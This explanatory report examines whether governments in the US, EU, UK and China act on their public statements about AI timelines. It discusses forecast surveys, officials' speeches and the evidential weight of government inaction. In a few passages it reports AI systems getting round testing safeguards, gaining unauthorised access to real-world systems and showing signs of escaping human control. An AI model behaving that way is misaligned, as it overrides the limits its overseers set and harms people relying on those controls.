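# Do Governments Act on Their Stated Beliefs About Transformative AI?

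## What would it mean for a government to act on an AI timeline?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Heads of government now tell the public that AI may soon improve itself or escape human control. A government that believed this would have reason to change its spending, its laws and its expectations for the economy. Determining whether governments have made such changes requires knowing what the forecasts predict and what would count as acting on one.

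### What the dates refer to

Officials and researchers give dates for several different AI milestones. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, whatever kind of system it is. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. In US documents this last term can be ambiguous, because since September 2026 the administration has also used "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI, including ordinary chatbots.

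Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, with little or no human involvement, and the better systems then do the next round. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued early on that this loop could lead to an "intelligence explosion", while critics such as François Chollet expect diminishing returns to stop it. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) traces this dispute. A partial loop already exists. In February 2026 OpenAI called a new coding model "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself", as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND. The loop matters to governments chiefly because it affects how much warning they would have. Superintelligence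 might follow AGI within months if the loop works, but might take a generation if it stalls.

AI forecasts depend heavily on which event is being forecast and how the question is worded. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) collected answers from 2,778 AI researchers. Their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues suggest that part of this 69-year gap arises because full automation requires businesses to deploy the machines as well as laboratories to build them. Even when the definition stays the same, the framing of the question shifts answers by ten to fifteen years. So a minister who says "by 2030" tells the public little without specifying what will arrive and where. For example, a company could have AGI on its own computers while hospitals and tax offices carried on much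 as before.

The minister should also say how likely the event is, since a proper timeline spreads probability over many years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, describes how the large researcher surveys do this. Each respondent gives several pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, making judgement calls at both steps. The median is the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, and it can differ from the single most likely year. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent, 2027 was their most likely year but their medians were later. They eventually added a note to their website to clarify this. The probabilities matter for policy because a one-in-ten chance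 of AGI by 2030 is ample reason to write a contingency plan, but not to rebuild the pension system.

### Where the forecasts stand

At the end of 2026, informed forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by more than twenty years, and the later ones come from a larger sample. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with strong records at predicting world events. In April and May 2026 it asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI by a demanding standard, as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nine-tenths of the non-physical tasks in every desk occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of this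 happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median was 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures, which is only a rough method, gives about a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, is at the short end of the range. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means AI so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI, even if those researchers were the best in the world. This forecast differs from the expert panel's partly because of definitions, since such an AI could exist in only one laboratory. But the group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate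 all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The panel was dating something close to this, so here the two do disagree. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing power fell in between at the start of the year, with central estimates in the 2030s.

Since 2024 forecasts have generally moved towards earlier dates, though the forecasters with the shortest timelines have shifted in both directions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects the earliest dates in the AI Futures group, moved his median for an intelligence explosion from 2027 to 2028 between the summer of 2024 and April 2025 (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*). That December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median for that milestone earlier again,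 from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The group's forecasts barely changed in August.

They changed their minds in November mainly because of one report. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving on a combined set of tests 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It also guessed that by October 2026 AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, this matches the 1.7-fold AI-driven acceleration that Lifland and colleagues put into their model. If METR had guessed 40%, the figure would have been nearer 1.4. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, points out two further weaknesses.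 Estimates of the overall speedup range from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, and the public version of METR's report omits the evidence for its finding that growth in computing power cannot explain the change. The forecast deserves attention, but it depends so heavily on a guess and a redacted passage that a finance minister could reasonably ask for more evidence.

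The longer forecasts also have a poor recent record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had been much too slow, AI experts somewhat too slow, and the heads of AI companies a little too fast. In December 2024 the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class in about 2054. By Todd's account, it seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The fastest scenario has been too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress was about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later raised that figure to 75%. These errors all concern capability. Most forecasters expected little visible effect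 on jobs and output by now, and Todd says they were right.

A sceptic should begin with that last fact. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, goes much further and puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero. He argues partly on philosophical grounds (computers, in a phrase he borrows, "don't give a damn") and partly that AI firms and defence contractors both profit from talk of imminent superintelligence. The point about profit is reasonable, but it fits less easily with the 1,171 employees of AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to help develop the means to slow their own line of work. Lindsay would answer that established firms gain from rules that burden newcomers. His near-zero estimate also depends on a strict definition of AGI as a single system that surpasses people in every area, and he made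 it before the advances of 2026.

A sceptic can make a stronger case by accepting all the test scores and doubting that AI will keep improving itself. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) allows that self-improvement may fizzle out, either because researchers cannot scale up good feedback and evaluation fast enough or because each further round demands sharply more resources. Making better chips also requires factories, and intelligence can speed up a factory only so much. On this view, which the evidence so far does not rule out, AI may be superhuman at mathematics next year and the economy may still take decades to look different.

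### One government, many opinions

Foreign policy specialists are as divided as the forecasters. In 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked 350 of them who would hold frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) by 2035 and what structures would govern it. They disagreed on most of this, but almost all thought governments were failing to keep up.

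Different parts of a government can hold different beliefs about AI timelines. A prime minister may accept a short timeline because an adviser does, while the finance ministry has never discussed it. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models and advises ministers on their risks, while the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) independently produces the official economic and fiscal forecasts. Nothing requires the two to share a view of 2030. In Washington, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates advanced models, but Congress decides its funding. A chancellor could therefore fully believe a warning about superintelligence and still present a budget based on forecasts by people who do not, and all of them could be sincere.

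Two people who accept the same forecast may still disagree about what to do, because they may differ in what they value, what options they have and how much risk they will accept. Sarma and colleagues illustrate this with a government official and a venture capitalist, but it applies equally to a treasury official and a security adviser.

### Preparing, speeding up and waiting

A government that expects powerful AI soon can prepare by putting money, law, staff and plans in place before the danger arrives. Preparation also includes acquiring the ability to slow AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* calls for this option to buy time, whether or not anyone uses it.

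A government can also act on a short timeline by trying to build transformative AI first. If AI will decide which countries are powerful, a short timeline is a reason to build data centres quickly and keep rules light. President Trump gave this reasoning in September 2026 when he rejected calls for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI, wins" (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). Such a policy may be reckless, but it does not show that the government doubts its stated timeline.

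A government should sometimes wait to act, as when a harm appears gradually and the remedy is quick. Sarma and colleagues think policy on jobs can largely follow observed effects such as displacement, whereas safety and security measures should respond to what the models can do. Waiting doesn't work when the remedy takes longer than the warning allows. For example, if a regulator needs three years to recruit staff and draft rules, it will be too late to address something that becomes dangerous in one year.

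From the outside, a government that has deliberately decided to wait looks much like one that has never considered the question. One way to tell them apart is to check whether the government has written down what would prompt it to act. The RAND review gives examples of suitable signs, including AI that completes several-week software projects on its own and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research.

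### Where action would show

Government spending is the easiest evidence to check, but it is also easy to misread. A large AI budget may consist almost entirely of computing centres and help for start-ups, which a government might well fund even if it thought AI no more important than broadband. Spending on testing models, defending networks and supporting displaced workers is better evidence of preparation.

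Laws and institutions show whether anyone has the power to act when action is needed. Relevant evidence includes whether an agency can require access to a model or only request it, whether the agency's posts are filled, and whether a statute covers AI that escapes control or only harms already reported in the news.

Planning assumptions attract less notice, but they may reveal more because officials seldom write them to impress anyone. They show up in budget forecasts of growth and taxable wages, in the number of accountants or radiologists a country trains, and in the warships it orders for service in the 2050s. If a government gave AGI by 2039 the one-in-five chance that the expert panel's answers imply, its long-range projections would probably include at least an alternative scenario for it, even if the central case assumed a longer timeline.

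Senior leaders' time is also limited, and governments can't borrow more of it the way they borrow money. A speech takes an afternoon, but a leader who chairs a weekly committee on AI, or uses scarce private time at a summit to discuss AI instead of trade, has to neglect other work.

Governments are often criticised for doing less than their warnings imply, but they can also act sincerely on a forecast that is wrong. Lindsay worries about states that spend heavily on AI at the expense of trained people, and about a financial crisis when the promised returns fail to appear. A government that had reset its plans with each revision from the AI Futures Project would have slowed its preparations in December 2025, sped them up in April and rushed them in November. One that had relied on the superforecasters would have been unprepared for much of 2026. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan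 without first agreeing how likely it is, and Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat AGI the same way. A state that did so might look inconsistent to anyone comparing its budget with its leader's most alarming speech, and still be better prepared than one that had planned around a single date.

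## What have governments said about how soon it will come?

Since the start of 2025, leaders and officials in the United States, Europe and China have spoken publicly about how fast AI is advancing. Their statements differ greatly in authority. A prime minister giving evidence to Parliament speaks for the whole government, which a former adviser on a podcast does not. The speakers also rarely use the forecasters' milestones, so any comparison has to allow for differences in terms, such as "human reasoning" in Brussels and "recursive self-improvement" in London.

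### The United States

Ben Buchanan was special adviser on AI in President Biden's White House. In March 2025, about six weeks after leaving office, he discussed the approach of AGI on Ezra Klein's *New York Times* podcast. Buchanan said the administration had been laying a foundation for something "that was not going to arrive during our time in office" but that its successors would have to deal with, for the sake of national security and the economy. He argued that one could "draw the lines on the graph" of the technology's progress and see that it was "coming pretty soon".

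Klein put the time frame at two to three years. He complained that conversations about AI policy begin with perhaps the most transformative technology in human history, but "things get a little hazy" when someone asks what to do about it. As he understood it, the Biden administration had done very little to hold the technology back, relying on voluntary measures and asking companies only to share safety data. He wondered whether, apart from export controls on chips, the two sides in Washington disagreed about policy or only about tone.

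Buchanan answered that officials should understand what they are doing before they act. He saw no inconsistency in expecting the technology soon without having a "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. He defended the chip controls as clearly worth adopting early because they gained time. He also pointed to the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, as something the next administration could use. This is a fair defence of not writing detailed rules, since nobody in 2024 could have drafted good ones for systems that did not yet exist, but a weaker defence of not taking steps that would help under almost any outcome, such as hiring specialists or obtaining the legal power to inspect models. Waiting also left a great deal to successors who might not share the forecast.

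President Trump's remarks in the autumn of 2026 were more about AI's dangers than about how soon transformative AI would arrive. On 14 September he called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported that month in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. In early November, a month after announcing a task force on the subject, he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported that month in *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

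In two months, the president went from denying the danger to calling it manageable, while still objecting to strong regulation. Officials can't infer from this when to be ready, because a person's view of the danger doesn't reveal how soon they expect superintelligence. Someone who expects it next year could still think the fear of it foolish. Trump's September remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" implies that something decisive is coming, but not whether the race will last two years or fifteen. The administration's frequent talk of "Super Intelligence" is no evidence of a short timeline either, because it now uses the phrase for every kind of AI.

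### The European Union

Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission (the EU's executive), is the only sitting leader in this record who gave a year as her own forecast. In Paris on 11 February 2025, she attributed the forecast to others, saying that "some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time" (von der Leyen, 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). By 20 May, she was making the forecast herself. She said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, officials thought AI would come near human reasoning only around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year" (von der Leyen, 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*).

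She made the remark to illustrate a point about budgeting. The EU fixes its spending for seven years at a time, and von der Leyen complained that the current budget allocates 90% of the money at the outset and has flexible funds worth less than 4%. She mentioned AI alongside storms, floods and heatwaves, and said that nobody could determine where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget. She used the new date mainly to show how wrong the old one had been, which might suggest that the new one could be wrong too.

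The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the documents behind the claim. The Commission took about three months to answer, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). It said it had relied on its staff's professional knowledge and on the scientific literature, and it named four experts. One was Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and Turing Award winner. The others were chief executives: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The ICCL then complained to the European Ombudsman that officials had used a chatbot to write the answer, because it contained a link to an address associated with ChatGPT. If they did, they may have compiled the list after von der Leyen made the claim in May, which would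 make it poor evidence of what she had relied on.

In November 2025 scientists published an open letter asking her to retract the statement. More than 70 had signed when the Irish broadcaster RTÉ covered it in *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, and the number soon passed 200. The signatories dismissed the executives' forecasts as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" (reprinted in peberanek, 2025, *AI a velká očekávání (4)*). They named the three executives but not Bengio, who does not sell AI products.

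Their complaint about method is harder to answer. The Commission had replaced a date close to the AI Impacts survey's median of 2047 with one that rested, as far as anyone could tell, on the opinions of four people. The new date did not strictly conflict with the survey's, because approaching human reasoning is a lower bar than beating people at every task, but the Commission did not explain the difference.

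Von der Leyen may have been roughly right, though on thin evidence. In Todd's scoring, company heads had come closer than AI experts despite their financial motives, so the Commission would have been further off if it had ignored everyone with a stake in AI companies. For mathematical reasoning, 2026 now looks a much better date than 2050. But "approach human reasoning" is so loose that people could argue for years about whether it has happened, and the large effects on jobs and output that would matter most to a budget planner have yet to appear.

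By then the Commission had backed away from her date. A spokesperson told RTÉ that it was not predicting human-level AI the following year, only saying that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested". The spokesperson added that responsible planning meant preparing for different scenarios, but the Commission did not say what the scenarios were or how likely it thought each one was.

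Other European officials have been no more exact. In its AI Continent plan, a strategy for building up European AI, the Commission expects the next frontier models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence" but does not say how far off that is. Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, cite this as speculation that has entered policy. They also object to a speech by Karsten Wildberger, Germany's minister for digital affairs, who said that machines had now overtaken people in intelligence, the quality that used to set humans apart. Taken literally, his claim means that this has already happened. They write that Wildberger offered no evidence for it and endorsed Huang in the same speech.

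### The United Kingdom

AI companies have been telling British prime ministers about fast progress since at least 2023. That year Rishi Sunak met Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in Downing Street, and they told him that AI's abilities were accelerating. "The pace of development was surprising even to them," Sunak recalled in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI grew out of that meeting.

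At the start of 2026 ministers still treated superintelligence as an open question. On 26 January the technology minister Baroness Lloyd told the House of Lords that people were still debating its definition and "whether it is achievable", according to the parliamentary record in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). Three days later, in a longer debate also published by Parallel Parliament, she said the government could not be sure how AI would develop over five, ten or twenty years. The director general of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, had already warned of "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control", as quoted by the House of Lords Library, but he called these potential future risks and did not say when they might arise.

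On 3 February 2026 Baroness Berger, a Labour peer, asked the government when it thought superintelligence would be developed. Lord Leong replied for the government that there was considerable debate and that "some experts believe that AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Berger thanked him for indicating that superintelligent AI was expected within the next couple of years. Her reply turned a possibility that some experts saw into an expectation, and made the date about two years earlier.

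A few minutes later Lord Ranger, a Conservative, told the House that most experts predicted AGI "between 2040 and 2045, if at all". He named no source, and he treated AGI and the "singularity" (a point after which machines improve themselves beyond human understanding) as the same thing. His dates are close to the medians in the large surveys, though slightly earlier. Ranger was speaking for himself, and his question was about helping small AI firms win government contracts, a subject in which he declared an interest as co-founder of an alliance of such firms. Leong answered the question about contracts but did not comment on the dates. The Lords therefore heard 2030, "the next couple of years" and 2040 to 2045 in one short session, and the minister did not say which the government was using.

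Another Conservative, Lord Markham, asked whether the government's best minds were preparing their own forecast, and when the House would see it. Leong replied with spending figures for AI projects. Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, pointed out that the second *International AI Safety Report*, published that day with guidance from 100 experts, had found general-purpose AI improving faster than anticipated. He proposed an expert commission on the likely effects. Leong pointed to AISI's testing of models instead. Testing can establish what a model does now, but someone still has to use the results to make a forecast for 2030, and no minister claimed to have one.

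The tone changed under Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July. On 30 November he gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. "The world is approaching a dangerous tipping point," he said in the statement published with the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He meant the onset of recursive self-improvement, and warned that people might be unable to control it. He had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier and was due to speak to Altman.

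He also told the MPs that it was "not all doom" and that he did not wish to be alarmist, The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham did not say when the tipping point would come. He came closest to giving a deadline when he discussed the agreement on AI that he hopes to reach while Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He said the world could not wait until the leaders' summit that November to act.

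Burnham's main source was a letter from AISI's two directors, which he asked them to publish that afternoon. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) reported that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They wrote that the prospect of self-improvement without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". They saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be good enough for much more capable systems.

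The directors' central judgement is that, on the current course, "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to ...". Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer and an adviser to the previous prime minister, had expressed much the same worry in May, when she told The Star that the speed of the technology relative to governments kept her up at night. Because the directors' judgement compares two speeds, it can be true whether AGI is two years away or twelve. It also depends on the current course continuing. If companies slowed down, or if research on oversight sped up, the warning might not come true, but the directors would not have been wrong to give it.

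The directors said they remained "highly uncertain" about this judgement. Burnham read that qualification out to the MPs, but his office's press release omits it and describes frontier models as advancing "much faster than anyone expected". Most forecasters did underestimate the pace, but *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred.

In January Baroness Lloyd had called for "evidence-based foresight" to guide the government's actions. Ten months later, the government's own testers told the prime minister in the directors' letter that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration, or of companies achieving self-improvement, might become available only after it had begun, according to Self (2026), in *Burnham*. A minister who accepts this cannot sensibly plan to wait for proof before starting work.

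### China

China's clearest statement came in November 2026 from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, in an essay whose title translates as *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. His comment appears in *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong from the same month.

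*Qiushi* matters because the party's Central Committee publishes it, and in China the party directs the state. Officials across the country read it for guidance, and Xi Jinping's speeches often appear at the front. An essay there shows that a view has become acceptable at a high level, so officials who share it can repeat it with less risk. But the journal does not make law, and its articles differ in rank. An article by Xi binds officials in a way that an ordinary essay does not. The nearest British equivalent to this essay might be a pamphlet approved by the governing party, which would carry less weight than a prime minister's evidence to MPs.

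The Chinese warning closely resembles Burnham's. Both describe signs that are already visible and an escalation that could follow, which might lead to a loss of control. The Chinese wording is more extreme, since Burnham did not mention human survival. Neither statement is much help to a ministry that needs to know how many years it has.

### Other governments

On 21 September 2026, a week after Trump's "hoax" remark, leaders and foreign ministers from twenty countries, including Norway, Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, signed a joint appeal. Von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The signatories listed that day in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) included nobody from the United States, China, Britain or France, though others could still join.

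The signatories wrote that AI systems had already got round testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They cited warnings from "leading scientists and executives" that development could outpace the ability to manage the risks, and concluded that industry, governments and society "must act now". In her May 2025 budget speech, von der Leyen had named a year and said "we expect". Sixteen months later, when the technology was far more advanced, she signed this text, which named no year and attributed the forecast to others.

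One of the appeal's proposals is for UN members to explore an international institution that could, among other things, bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed". Governments could agree on such thresholds without agreeing on when AI would reach them, so they would have less need for a date. The signatories did not say what the thresholds should be.

### How much a planner could use

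| Date | Speaker | Timing | Basis given |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Ben Buchanan, former White House adviser | "Coming pretty soon"; two to three years in Klein's summary | Trend in the technology |
| May 2025 | Ursula von der Leyen, European Commission | "Next year", for AI that approaches human reasoning | Bengio and three chief executives, named later |
| February 2026 | Lord Leong, for the UK government | By 2030, for AI that exceeds human capabilities | "Some experts" |
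| September 2026 | Leaders and ministers from twenty countries, with the Commission | No year | "Leading scientists and executives" |
| September to November 2026 | President Trump | No year in the reported remarks | None in the reported remarks |
| November 2026 | Essay in *Qiushi* | Warning signs "already" visible | Behaviour of current models |
| 30 November 2026 | Andy Burnham, UK prime minister | "Approaching"; no year | AISI's letter and talks with company heads |

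None of these speakers gave a probability for any date. When a year or range does appear, the government concerned is only weakly committed to it. Klein supplied the range of two to three years, Leong attributed 2030 to unnamed experts, and the Commission disowned von der Leyen's "next year" within six months. The later and more urgent warnings contain no year. Speakers may have grown more cautious, or less sure as events sped up.

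The statements are also less independent of one another than they appear. Altman and Amodei advised Sunak in 2023, and the Commission cited both in 2025. Amodei then briefed Burnham in November 2026, with Altman due to follow. When several governments say that AI is moving faster than expected, they are partly repeating the same few executives. AISI is the best exception, because its staff had tested more than thirty models by January 2026 and can form their own opinion. Even so, Baroness Lloyd credited that testing to close collaboration with the laboratories.

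British officials can be more definite about a narrower danger. The National Cyber Security Centre has said the country should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within the next two years, according to The Straits Times. That is specific enough for a water company to budget for. Statements about AGI, superintelligence and self-improvement mostly warn that AI is advancing quickly and that people might lose control of it. A permanent secretary who read all of them would not learn whether to have a plan ready by next spring or by 2035.

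## How can anyone tell whether officials believe what they say?

A minister can warn about superintelligence without giving anything up, because the speech commits nobody to spending money and few voters will remember it if the danger never comes. Economists call such statements cheap talk. They can be informative when the speaker has no reason to mislead, but most are consistent with several different beliefs. In December 2025 Kanishka Narayan, a British technology minister, said in a written answer on superintelligence that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" but that the possibility "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). A minister who expected superintelligence in 2029 could have written that, and so could one who thought it was nonsense and wanted to avoid a row.

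Public words can also understate a belief. Dean Ball was the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and now works at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. In September 2025 he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that his public writing had defended open-source AI mainly as good for innovation. His real motive was a fear that a few companies would gain too much power, but he chose arguments that would make sense to readers at the time. A minister who talks only about growth and jobs may be doing the same.

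### Choices and costs

Revealed preference means inferring what people believe or want from what they do. It works well for a shopper who picks apples over pears at the same price, but less well when a choice depends on a forecast, because the action then reflects the person's beliefs, values and options together. A householder without flood insurance may think a flood is unlikely, be short of money, or expect the state to pay for repairs. Government actions are harder still to interpret, because a budget results from bargaining between ministries and may match nobody's preferences.

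A costly signal, meaning an act that would not be worthwhile for someone who did not mean it, is stronger evidence. A government that gives a regulator the power to halt a domestic company's training run risks losing the company's investment, and would have little reason to take that risk if it thought the danger fictional. But the person whose belief is in question must bear the loss. Ministers spend public money, so spending a billion pounds may hurt a minister less than a quarrel with backbenchers. The act must also make little sense for any other purpose, so building most data centres would not count.

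Campaigners have had to apply this reasoning. Between late 2024 and May 2025, Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for binding rules on the most powerful AI, briefed more than 70 members of the British and devolved parliaments. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she explains that they were nearly always polite, so her organisation could learn nothing from their politeness. The better evidence was whether they would make introductions, sponsor an event or sign a public statement that AI poses a risk of extinction, as one in three did.

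Parliamentary staff had predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", so the early signatories probably thought they were risking some ridicule. *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* (García Martínez, 2026) reports that more than 100 had signed by February 2026. Signing is less risky when so many others have signed, so it is weaker evidence of belief. Even the early signatories risked less than they would have by voting against their own party.

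### Four explanations of weak action

If a government warns about AI and then does little, its officials may not believe the warning. Some may have rejected it, while others may be repeating it without ever having thought about it.

Officials may instead believe that AGI could arrive early but give it a low probability, or discount it because it lies beyond their time in office. A low probability can be a good reason to forgo some precautions. If a precaution costs £100 million and would prevent £5 billion of damage if AGI arrives early, it is worth buying when the probability of early arrival is above 2%. A £2 billion precaution against the same damage is worth buying only above 40%. An official who puts the probability at 10% should therefore buy only the cheaper one.

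Officials may also believe the forecast but lack the power to act on it, or not know what would help. Finally, they may believe it and decide that the best response is to develop transformative AI before anyone else does.

| Explanation | What officials would say in private | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| They do not believe it | They are more sceptical than in their speeches | Neglect even cheap precautions |
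| They discount it or give it a low probability | They worry, but quote long odds or distant dates | Take cheap precautions, refuse expensive ones, and do more as the odds rise |
| They are unable to act or do not know how | They complain about colleagues, rules or a lack of options | Draft plans and bills that fail, then move quickly when an obstacle goes |
| They choose to race | They fear losing to a rival | Spend heavily on chips and power, and keep rules light |

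Much of the public record fits more than one explanation. A lack of AI laws, for example, could result from either disbelief or a deadlocked legislature. Officials' private remarks, and whether they take easy precautions, are better evidence of which explanation is right. Several explanations can also be true at once, since parts of the same government may disagree.

### Does inaction prove disbelief?

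Some contributors to LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, two websites where people worried about AI discuss what to do about it, have treated government inaction as close to proof of disbelief. One commented on *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, a LessWrong post about the Buchanan interview, that if officials really knew, they would nationalise or ban the AGI companies, which openly say they will upset the existing balance of power. Since officials had done nothing like this, the commenter concluded, "The government hasn't a clue." The commenter doubted the companies' claims, but thought that a reasonable person must give superintelligence by 2028 at least a 10% chance, and that this was enough to justify drastic action.

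The argument depends on believers doing what their belief would justify. Officials might accept the 10% and still think nationalisation would make matters worse, or lack the votes for it. Ball, for example, told Wiblin that he puts the chance of superintelligence within twenty years at 80–90%, yet he opposes most early regulation because "we just don't know enough yet about the shape of this technology". He fears that rules written too soon would lock in the wrong institutions. He is an imperfect test, since his twenty-year window is much looser than 2028, but he shows that someone can hold a strong belief about AI and still argue for restraint.

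Other contributors raised different objections. One said that a government is too large and incoherent to know anything beyond a few headlines, although some teams inside it may understand the subject well. Another pointed out that the interview concerned an administration that had already left office, and read Vice President Vance as believing both that AI will be extremely powerful and that it needs no safety measures. On that reading, a lack of regulation would be a sign of belief. A third suggested that a government knows a thing once it turns its full attention on it, like the Eye of Sauron in Tolkien. Someone replied that the Eye had looked straight at the Fellowship and still failed to guess that they meant to destroy the ring.

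Governments also hear many grand claims from companies. Rocket makers plan to settle Mars, cryptocurrency firms set out to replace national currencies, and fusion start-ups have raised billions of dollars on the promise of almost limitless power. An official who doubted every such promise would have been right most of the time. Anyone who defends inaction on these grounds accepts that it reflects disbelief and argues only that the disbelief was sensible, which concedes more than the other defences do. This defence has also weakened since 2025, as AI has done much of what its makers said it would.

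Some critics infer from the way governments court AI companies that officials are too ready to believe forecasts of AGI. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, an article from Tech Policy Press, describes policymakers as eager to satisfy firms that claim they can deliver AGI, perhaps because politicians with insoluble problems crave what those firms are selling. The LessWrong commenter drew the opposite conclusion, taking governments' willingness to leave the companies alone as a sign that officials had not grasped the forecast.

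### How far inaction should move an observer

A small calculation shows how much inaction is worth as evidence. Suppose an observer starts with a 50% probability that a government's officials believe in a short timeline. Suppose also that a government of believers would take no serious precautions with probability 0.6, for any of the reasons above, and a government of unbelievers with probability 0.95. These numbers are only illustrative. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of belief after the observer sees inaction:

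(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.30 ÷ 0.775 ≈ 0.39

In a hypothetical group of 200 governments, half believe what they say. Sixty of the believers and 95 of the others do nothing, so seeing a government do nothing lowers an observer's estimate that its officials believe from 50% to only about 39% (60 of 155). Action is much stronger evidence. Forty believers and five others act, so an observer who sees a government act can be 89% confident that its officials believe what they say.

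Inaction is strong evidence of disbelief only if governments that believe what they say almost always act. To lower the estimated chance that a government believes from 50% to 5%, an observer would have to assume that only one believing government in twenty would do nothing. The LessWrong commenter assumed roughly this, which is a lot to assume about any legislature.

Several years of inaction are weaker evidence of insincerity than they seem. If each year were an independent test, a second year of inaction would lower the estimated probability that officials are sincere to about 29%. But the same hostile committee may block a bill in both years, and then the second failure adds almost no evidence.

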